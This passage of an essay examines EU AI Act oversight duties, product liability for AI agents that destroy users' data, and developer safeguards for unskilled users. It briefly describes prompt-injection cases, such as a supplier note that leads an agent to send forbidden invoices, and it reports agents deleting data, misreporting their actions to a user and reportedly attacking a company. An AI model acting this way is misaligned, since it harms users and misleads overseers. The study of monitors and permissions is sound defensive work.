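| Intervention | Include a stop button, or something similar, that halts the agent safely | Suspend use if the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights |

The rows are the four conditions for oversight that Passi and Singh set out, and the two articles cover all of them.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires the provider to enable supervisors to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system. A notice on the screen might satisfy this wording, but it would probably achieve little, as the warning about incomplete tests did in the programming experiment.

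A stricter reading would start from the requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively". A developer could hardly claim that approval prompts meet this requirement if users refuse only about one in seven dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. No court has chosen between the two readings.

### Nobody takes the employer's place at home

Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, but excludes anyone who does so for a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who uses an agent on their own inbox therefore has no duties under Article 26. This is sensible, because a parent can't appoint a trained supervisor for the family laptop, but the Act doesn't give anyone else the duties an employer would have. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left this definition and Articles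 14 and 26 unchanged.

The provider's duties under Article 14 depend on the system and not on who uses it, so a private user of a high-risk agent should still get the stop button. The wording fits awkwardly, though. It assumes that the provider supplies the system to a deployer, and it allows the provider to leave some oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. At home there is no deployer to do that, so the provider should arguably build those measures into the product. This is a reasonable interpretation, but an untested one. (Britain's law on self-driving cars is clearer, since it names a company that answers for the driving.)

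### When a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk

Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two ways a system can become high-risk. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs independent safety checks, such as a lift or a toy, or its provider may intend it for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment decisions or credit scoring. Systems intended for a listed purpose are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. Annex III does not list tidying an inbox or sorting photographs.

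A general-purpose agent is hard to classify because it can do these chores and also shortlist job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, would classify such an agent by how the provider presents it. The agent would count as high-risk if the provider describes it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Banning a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes it.

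A developer that advertised an agent "for any job" could therefore have to meet Article 14 for the whole product, which would also benefit people who used it only at home. But the developer could avoid this by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials. It would then have no duties to home users under Article 14, even though the agent could still delete their files.

As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is classified as high-risk. A developer therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by keeping a person involved or promising that users are "always in control".

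An exclusion could also leave a small employer with more duties. Suppose a café owner uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, although the developer has ruled out that use. If this changes the system's intended purpose, the café owner becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original developer would normally have to help, for instance by disclosing known failures, but the Omnibus exempts a developer from this if it clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidance on when someone other than the original developer becomes the provider.

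According to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the drafts address "complex or agentic systems". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Training and postponed dates

The duty to promote "AI literacy" in Article 4 applies to all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Originally, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Omnibus, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates to 27 July, weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers made the change mainly because of the burden on smaller companies.

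Article 4 covers staff and others who operate a system on the organisation's behalf, so a developer has to help its own employees, but not its customers, understand agents. Extending the duty to customers might not achieve much, since a general course doesn't give people feedback on their own mistakes.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for systems in products such as lifts and toys. Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not yet apply.

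A system already on the market when the duties start does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. Whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change matters a lot for agents, and the Omnibus doesn't settle this.

### How well the Act fits agents

In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. In support of the first point, they quote a Commission answer that an agent contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which together make it an AI system.

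Gardhouse and her co-authors mainly criticise the Act for assuming that a system's limits and risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent's risks depend on the tools and accounts that people connect to it, which the supplier of the model can't fully foresee. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which presupposes that their tasks have a right answer. They give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Tidying an inbox raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

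They also find the oversight rules ill-suited to systems that developers build to work largely without people. This is a strong objection to any scheme that relies on a person following each step. It is a weaker objection to the requirements for a stop button and a way to reverse results, because these become more useful as an agent works more independently.

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which a voluntary code of practice sets out in detail. They have to examine how a model behaves when it uses tools and takes a series of actions. But the code concerns risks to society, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a developer could follow it and still release an agent that deletes a family's photographs.

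### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and the developer as its manufacturer. A manufacturer has to compensate people for certain kinds of harm caused by a defective product, even if nobody was negligent.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts ask what the public at large may expect, not what one customer expected. The factors they must consider include:

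- how the manufacturer presents the product, including its design and instructions;
- how people can reasonably be expected to use it;
- the specific needs of the group it is meant for;
- the effect of any ability to learn after release.

The Directive's preamble explains how to apply these factors. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, for example by children or by a machine operator who loses concentration. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

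All of this favours an unskilled user. A developer that sells an agent to beginners would find it hard to argue that those beginners should have known how to configure a sandbox. Approval fatigue resembles a machine operator's lapse of concentration, so a developer should probably plan for it. Courts can use a preamble as guidance, but it does not bind them, and no court has yet applied these passages to an agent.

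Under the Directive, developers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This would be a weak defence for an agent that deletes files, since that danger is well known. Releasing a better version of a product also doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. For example, Replit's switch from a shared database to separate ones would not automatically count against the shared one. This rule is useful because developers might otherwise hesitate to improve their safeguards after an accident.

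### A family's photographs

Suppose a family subscribes to an agent for private use and asks it to free up space on a laptop. It permanently deletes 6,000 photographs that it takes for duplicates. A recovery company charges €600 and saves half of them. (The case and its figures are invented.)

Any family member who lost photographs could claim, including a teenager who never accepted the developer's terms. They could claim against the developer or a company that sold the agent under its own name. If another company supplied a defective language model for the agent, they could demand the full amount from either that company or the developer. If the developer is outside the EU, they could also claim against its importer or authorised representative.

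The family would have to prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered a loss and that the defect caused it. Three rules make this easier:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes.
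- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family has to show only that a defect, or its connection with the loss, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works.

The developer may contest each of these presumptions.

A request to free up space invites some deletion, so deleting the photographs is less obviously a malfunction than it would be if the family had asked the agent to sort them by year. The developer could argue that the agent did a poor job, and the Directive concerns whether a product is safe, not whether it works well. The family could answer that the Directive lists the destruction of data as a form of damage, so a safe product must offer some protection against it. The family seems to have the better argument, but the question is still open.

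If they win, they recover the €600, and no cap in the developer's terms can reduce it. National law determines whether they get anything for the sentimental value of the 3,000 missing photographs. If they had kept a free backup, they would have little to claim, because they could restore the files.

The court may reduce or refuse compensation if the family's own fault contributed to the loss. If the court put their share of the fault at 25 per cent, they would receive €450. The Directive's text and preamble give only limited guidance on what counts as fault.

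| What the family did | Whether it would reduce the compensation |
|---|---|
| Failed to install an update that would have prevented the loss | It could, if they were negligent (the preamble gives this example) |
| Approved the deletion after dozens of harmless prompts | Untested, but they could argue that the developer should have expected it |
| Turned off the recycle bin after a clear explanation of the risk | Untested, but a much better argument for a reduction |
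| Kept no backup | Untested, and national courts may disagree |

The rule is stricter for the developer when an outsider contributes to the damage. If an attacker used prompt injection to make a defective agent delete the photographs, the attacker's role would not reduce the compensation the developer owes the family.

### A freelancer's client files

Suppose a freelance photographer gives the same agent the same instruction, and it deletes pictures she took for clients. She pays €600 for the recovery and €3,000 to repeat a shoot.

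She gets nothing for either under the Directive, because it covers only data not used for professional purposes. According to the preamble, even data she used partly for work would not count, although the rule for physical property is less strict.

| What the agent destroys | Private use only | Private and professional use | Professional use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
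| Physical property | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The lawmakers excluded data used for both private and work purposes because they feared too many lawsuits. Large companies can protect themselves by negotiating contracts or buying insurance. A freelancer has hardly any power to negotiate with the developer of a mass-market agent, and she may know no more about agents than the family does. The AI Act still treats her as a deployer because she uses the agent for work.

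Her carelessness would make no difference under the Directive, because she has no claim under it that could be reduced. It could matter if she sued under national law for breach of contract or negligence, as the Directive leaves her free to do. In a negligence claim she would have to prove that the developer was at fault, and in either claim the developer might be able to rely on its liability cap.

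Her clients' position is less clear. A couple who lost their wedding pictures are private people, but the photographer was using the files professionally, and the Directive doesn't specify whose use matters.

Many of the losses in earlier cases would not count either, even if they had happened in the EU and involved a product new enough for the Directive to apply.

| Loss | Whether the Directive covers this kind of loss |
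|---|---|
| Summer Yue's emails | Yes, if she used the account only privately |
| Luo's reports for his clients | No, because he used them professionally |
| Jason Lemkin's business contacts | No, for the same reason (and the data came back) |
| $600 spent on an unwanted vacuum cleaner | No, because it is purely a financial loss |
| A place in a fitness class | No, because nobody suffered injury or lost property or data |

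The Directive doesn't cover lost money, an important gap for agents that shop and pay. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French report on what companies that sell agents will owe, also stresses this. It contrasts the Directive with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes.

### Free software and older agents

Even if her emails counted, Yue might have had no claim against OpenClaw. The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository normally isn't a commercial activity. Supplying software becomes commercial if the supplier charges for it, or collects personal data in exchange and uses that data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or ability to work with other products.

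A company that builds free software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in that software, even if it charges customers nothing. If Tencent offered QClaw in the EU, it would therefore be liable for a defect in OpenClaw's code, while volunteers who wrote the code would not.

OpenClaw itself is now a borderline case, because companies pay some of its maintainers. The preamble helps the project's case, because under it, contributing to free software doesn't count as putting that software on the market. But a court could find that the project as a whole has become a commercial activity.

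The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and the 1985 law continues to apply to older ones. Software counts as a new product if an update substantially modifies it, so replacing an agent's model might bring an older agent under the new rules. If the developer had foreseen such replacements in its original risk assessment, the change might not count as substantial.

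People also need their own country to turn the Directive into national law, which was due by the same date. On 4 December, Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that in October Germany was well advanced and Spain was at an early stage. In a country that is late, the family generally couldn't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, but the courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

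### The argument over further liability rules

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people like the freelancer to prove claims based on a company's fault, including claims for losses that product liability law leaves out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. Interviewed by Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discussed the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist groups allied with Commission president Ursula von der Leyen are divided over reviving the rules. A Green member dismissed the idea that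 liability threatens innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

Italy already has its own rules on harm caused by AI. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that covers anyone harmed by an AI system. It provides for the disclosure of evidence and a rebuttable presumption that the system caused the harm, and it lets the injured person claim directly against the defendant's insurer. If these rules cover lost business data, an Italian photographer would have a better chance of recovering her €3,600 than a colleague who used the same agent in a country without such rules.

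## What developers would owe to users who cannot supervise

Under Europe's new liability rules, a developer may have to pay if its agent deletes a family's photographs, but the rules don't describe how to build an agent that avoids deleting them. Researchers and companies have proposed partial answers, which together amount to seven duties. Developers would test their agents with unskilled users; ship protective defaults; limit what agents can access and keep their actions reversible; ask only questions that users can answer; match an agent's freedom to the risk and the user's skill; keep records and offer redress; and market their agents truthfully.

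### Recommendations for developers and employers

Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also recommend giving users simple controls for limiting an agent before it starts, with guidance on what each control does. Finally, they recommend tailoring the information to the user, because an expert doing high-stakes work may need the full record of an agent's actions, while a novice may need alerts and a short summary.

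Their recommendations to deployers concern the workplace. Before adopting an agent, an employer should secure access to its logs and the right to an independent review. It should also decide who may halt the agent or withdraw its passwords, and give those people the time, training and authority to do so. Teams and the wider organisation should review the agent's work too, so that oversight doesn't depend on one person.

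Mitchell and colleagues ask more of the user. They want developers to add friction, meaning steps that make people think before they approve something. An agent could have users record their own view before it shows its recommendation, or ask at a risky moment, "what evidence would change your mind?" They also want "decision design", which saves people's attention for the decisions that need it. The agent would work freely within set limits and present related actions as one batch, and software would check anything that requires no judgement. Employers would add breaks, move people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI so that they keep the skill to judge the AI's work.

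Mitchell and her co-authors assembled these remedies from earlier research and some ideas of their own, but did not test the combination on people supervising agents. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Much of the programme also depends on an employer. Someone sorting a private inbox has no colleague to take the next shift, so the product would have to compensate for that missing support.

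### Testing with unskilled users

Passi and Singh argue that developers can make an agent's work understandable only through repeated, user-centred design. Developers can test a design better by planting known mistakes in the agent's work and counting how many users stop them than by asking users how they feel. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reported a strong sense of control under all three permission designs, including the one that protected them least. In early interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, users realised only afterwards that they had accepted plausible results without checking them properly.

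Such a test can be cheap. The permission study paid people outside the software industry $10 each to supervise a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, which took about 11 minutes. It collected 121 complete submissions in two days, so the payments came to about $1,210. Recruitment fees and researchers' time would add to that, but a company with a million users could afford to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the approval screen. A short simulation can't show how people behave after months with their own money at stake.

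Software tests are not a substitute for human oversight. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system with 4,286 tests, all of which passed during most of the silent failures it examines. Having a person look at the product from a user's perspective revealed more of these failures than any other method, so the team set aside half an hour a week for it. The paper covers only one system and focuses on failures the tests missed, which exaggerates the advantage of human checks over tests.

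### Defaults, access and undo

A protective default, such as Replit's separate databases, helps people who never open the settings. When developers leave the choice to users, many postpone it. In the permission study, 35 people each set four rules, for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask", which postpones the decision, for 114 of the 140 rules. Only ten people chose "never" for reading private information, although no task that day required the agent to read any. A developer could set that rule to "never" by default and let users grant access for a task that needs it. Those tasks would then take an extra step, which some people would resent.

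Permissions should also be narrow. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes certifying agents for particular tasks, so that an agent allowed to compare products would not also be authorised to pay for them, or one allowed to summarise messages to send them. At Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to grant a role with full control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch, but an agent without the power to grant such roles could not have made the mistake.

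Narrow permissions take work to build because agents use tools from many suppliers, and somebody has to determine which ones can spend money or delete data. The permission study also tested a model that labelled tools based on their descriptions. Its labels would have let through 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Developers of consumer products should therefore check the labels by hand or enforce the limit in the mail or bank account itself.

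When an agent can change something, the user needs a way to undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of reversibility for agents' actions. An action's class depends on the details of the command as well as the tool, and the scheme specifies what the software must save beforehand. The paper's draft labels disagreed with the tools' own for 118 of the 481 tools compared. The draft labels may be wrong too, since they matched only 75 of the 148 ratings that an AI-assisted reviewer approved. Experiments with files, databases and browsers show that recovery also depends on what has changed since the action. For example, restoring last week's version of a document can erase this week's edits.

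*POLAR* (2026) goes further by working out the recovery steps in advance, so that the user can inspect them before approving an action. This would suit a hotel booking with free cancellation. An agent cannot take back an email that a stranger has read, so the best it can do is hold the email for a few minutes before sending. The permission study similarly suggests a countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. These protections would require extra storage from developers and make users wait longer.

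### Questions the user can answer

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an approval request that a careful user could easily judge wrongly. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the user cannot tell from the request that the file contains what they had forbidden.

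They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
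| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the user still had to compare the agent's actions with the original instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same information around the consequence had an uncertain effect. The adjusted gain was about eight percentage points, with a plausible range from 20 points better to four points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. Developers should therefore ask few, clear questions and should not rely on the answers to stop attacks.

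Users can most easily answer questions about their own wishes, such as whether a certain person should have their new address. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared whether an action matched what they wanted, and whether they could undo it and work out afterwards what had happened. A good question could cover all three in two sentences.

### Matching freedom to risk and skill

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the role the user plays. The last column applies them to the inbox.

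| Level | The user's role | How the agent tidies an inbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user sorts, and the agent helps when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks about the user's preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
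| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the agent or shut it down, but not redirect it |

Feng and his co-authors treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user often, or let a simple one do a well-defined chore alone. OpenAI made such a choice when it withheld automatic approval from the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as a precaution, which Hall reports it did at one point.

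A higher level of autonomy requires less of the user's time but not necessarily less skill. An approver at level 4 may have to judge a technical action without having followed the work, and Feng and his colleagues leave open how to prevent rubber-stamping. For unskilled users, level 3 seems a better fit for decisions about taste, and level 5 for chores that are easy to undo. A developer could combine both levels in one product, with an agent that labels newsletters on its own but consults the user about what to buy.

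Huang describes a Google DeepMind proposal to delegate a task only if software can verify the outcome. This would exclude much of what people want from an agent, including a tidy inbox. The rule works better for deciding what an agent may do unsupervised. Software can confirm that an agent moved 80 messages and deleted none, so the agent can do that much on its own.

Feng and his co-authors propose "autonomy certificates" to prevent developers from simply choosing their own label. A developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it never acts above a certain level of autonomy. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would test the claim and issue a certificate naming the highest permitted level. Giving the agent a new tool or using it in a new setting would require renewal.

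The proposed test first has the agent work alone, then adds human help in stages until the agent succeeds often enough. In a hypothetical test with a target of 95 per cent of tasks, an agent that completes 70 per cent alone, 80 per cent with approvals and 96 per cent when it can ask about preferences would be at level 3. But the helper may be an expert or another AI system, so the result could overstate what an unskilled user would achieve. The outside body should use ordinary users as the helpers when it certifies a consumer product.

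*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools for issuing, revoking and checking certificates for agents, much as browsers check who owns a website. It also cautions that an agent under regular human oversight is not necessarily more trustworthy. A certificate of autonomy indicates how much the agent involves its user, but not how well that user catches mistakes.

### Records, redress and marketing

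After a mistake, a user needs to find out what the agent did. Passi and Singh warn against relying on the agent's own account, which misled Jason Lemkin about his database. Hossain and colleagues built a system that records the commands the agent actually issued. A developer could turn such a record into plain sentences with an undo button beside each. The record would also contain private messages, so the developer should let users delete it.

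A record is of little use to someone who can't get their money back. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, says a business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. This protects a customer misled by a shop's agent, but it doesn't settle who pays when the customer's own agent makes the mistake.

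Developers could fill that gap by refunding losses from actions the user had not authorised. In the inbox example, $1 million of harm remained after the developer had added safeguards and one question. Paying for all of it would cost $1 per user a year, plus the expense of handling claims, including false ones. Users could bear a small fixed part of each loss so that they still had a reason to check prices.

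Truthful marketing costs a developer little beyond the sales that exaggeration would have won. One reason to avoid promises like OpenAI's "always in control" is that people in the permission study felt in control even when they were poorly protected, so customers would have little reason to doubt the claim. A developer could instead state which actions the agent can't take and how quickly the stop button works.

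### Strengthening the user's judgement or replacing it

People who want developers to do more disagree about what to ask of them. Mitchell and her colleagues want to keep users alert and competent. Anthropic has moved most routine approvals to an automated check.

Anthropic argues that most people end up clicking through approval prompts. If so, adding more approval steps may just lead to more clicking. In Anthropic's own figures, the automated check does much better than approval prompts, at least for obviously dangerous commands.

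In the permission study, a model screened the agent's actions first for one group. It sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved 46 per cent of them. Some of these approvals were reasonable; a traveller, for example, may be glad that the agent offered to call the airport. But 16 of 44 people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven actions, along with three that the user's tasks required. The screening was good at finding doubtful actions but could not identify which ones the user wanted.

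Mitchell and her co-authors think that companies misjudge what people need. They criticise Anthropic's general approach because it relies on instructions given at the start and on the agent to call the user back, which it won't do if it hasn't noticed its own mistake. They also warn of a feedback loop if a developer trains its models on user approvals, because tired users who approve anything fluent will teach the models to write plans that are easy to skim.

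Models, like people, are prone to missing failures that look like success. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents recognised a problem in 91 per cent of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27 per cent of trials in which the tool had worked. These agents were judging the results of their own tools, so a separate check might do better. But *When Errors Become Narratives* reports that a model used as a judge had faults of its own and reported text as missing when it was present.

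In practice the two sides overlap. Mitchell and her colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes. They mainly disagree about who should handle ordinary cases. For unskilled users, the evidence favours automated checks, because friction can't give people knowledge they lack. For a programmer or doctor who is responsible for the result, keeping the skill to judge it is worth some lost time.

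The system from Hossain and colleagues combines the two. One record of the agent's actions supplies both the sentence on the approval screen and an automatic block. The monitor detected 89 per cent of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43 to 5 per cent, with slight disruption to legitimate work. The monitor also distinguishes violations from cases where it lacks evidence. It blocked both in the tests, but a consumer product could ask the user about some of the uncertain cases, provided the user knows the missing fact.

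### Objections to these duties

Skilled users may find this paternalistic. The objection is weak when they can change the default. Claude Code's users can leave auto mode, and if its check refuses a request to send secrets outside the company, they can run the command themselves. The objection is stronger against a complete ban, which makes most sense where a mistake would hurt other people. But an easy opt-out can leave beginners exposed. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An exemption that covers one kind of action and expires after a day would respect experts without leaving beginners permanently exposed.

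Measuring how well people supervise means monitoring them. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest tracking how long users spend on reviews, how often they disagree with the agent, and whether they catch planted errors. They admit this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to evaluate staff. A company that collected the same data from people at home could tell when they were tired and inattentive. Keeping the measurements on the user's device and deleting them afterwards would avoid most of these problems. Automated checks also raise privacy concerns, because they have to read the user's instructions.

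Small developers can't do everything a large company can. They could share some of the work, such as compiling a list of which actions are reversible. A developer that can't make purchases safe can leave purchasing out of its agent. Volunteers who publish an experiment for other programmers should owe much less than a company selling to beginners.

The most awkward objection is that the leading laboratories have struggled to control their own agents. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

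These failures are a good reason not to take a developer's word for its safeguards, but users know less about the agent than the developer does and have fewer ways to stop it. Independent verification is a better response than relying on users, though it is still uncommon. Huang cites an index of 30 leading agents in which 25 had no disclosed internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing.

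Anthropic paid outside firms to attack auto mode, and one of them kept some of its attacks secret so that the company could not prepare for them. But a developer that hires its own testers also chooses what they test. An independent body could require specific results, such as proof that the stop button works from a phone and that the agent can't delete anything permanently. It could also publish how many planted mistakes unskilled users caught. This would expose advertised safeguards that don't exist, though it wouldn't reveal every danger, and an update could invalidate the results.

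### Testing or licensing users instead

A government could require people to pass a test before they use an agent, as governments do for driving. This would spare skilled users the restrictions that beginners need.

A test of what users know cannot show whether they will be paying attention in three months. Licensed drivers look at their phones, and advanced programmers missed more than two in five silent defects. The test would also have to cover everything people use the agent for, from tax to travel. In the inbox example, a ten-minute test for a million users would take $2.5 million worth of their time and prevent no deletions. Anyone who failed could still use free software.

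Restricting particular powers is more promising than restricting the whole product. For instance, a developer could have users practise restoring a file from a backup before the agent can delete files permanently. This takes a minute, teaches a useful skill and leaves the rest of the product open to everyone. Safe design remains necessary, because a user who passes can still approve the wrong deletion.

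### An agent for email and shopping

Suppose a company sells an agent that handles private email and shopping. The table shows one way the company could meet each duty. The limits are invented, and the company would adjust them after testing. Software outside the model enforces these limits.

| Duty | What the developer does | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test with unskilled users | Plants mistakes such as a wrong recipient, and delays the release if too many people miss them | Nothing |
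| Ship protective defaults | Lets the agent archive email but never delete it permanently, and leaves buying switched off | Whether to switch buying on |
| Limit access and allow undo | Separates reading from sending and comparing from paying, and holds each outgoing email for ten minutes | Which accounts to connect and how much the agent may spend |
| Ask answerable questions | States the consequence, as in "This gives your home address to a seller you have never used" | Yes or no |
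| Match freedom to risk and skill | Lets the agent sort newsletters alone, but has it ask before every purchase and every email to a new person | Whether it may write to certain people without asking |
| Keep records and offer redress | Lists every action in plain words, and refunds purchases the user did not approve, less the first $20 | Whether something was a mistake |
| Market truthfully | Advertises what the agent can't do and how often testers missed its mistakes | Whether to use it at all |

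The user asks this agent to clear out old newsletters and find a vacuum cleaner for under $300. The agent archives 200 newsletters without asking, because the user can restore them with one click. It then recommends a $280 model and asks whether to order it, giving the price, the shop and the return deadline. If the user doesn't answer, it buys nothing. If hidden instructions on a web page lead the agent to try to buy a $600 model, the payment fails because it exceeds the spending limit.

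The user still has to know whether $280 is a sensible amount to spend and whether the new vacuum cleaner needs to pick up dog hair. They may also approve a purchase from a dishonest shop. The agent could mistake a letter from the new landlord for a newsletter and archive it, and the user wouldn't see it until they went looking for it.
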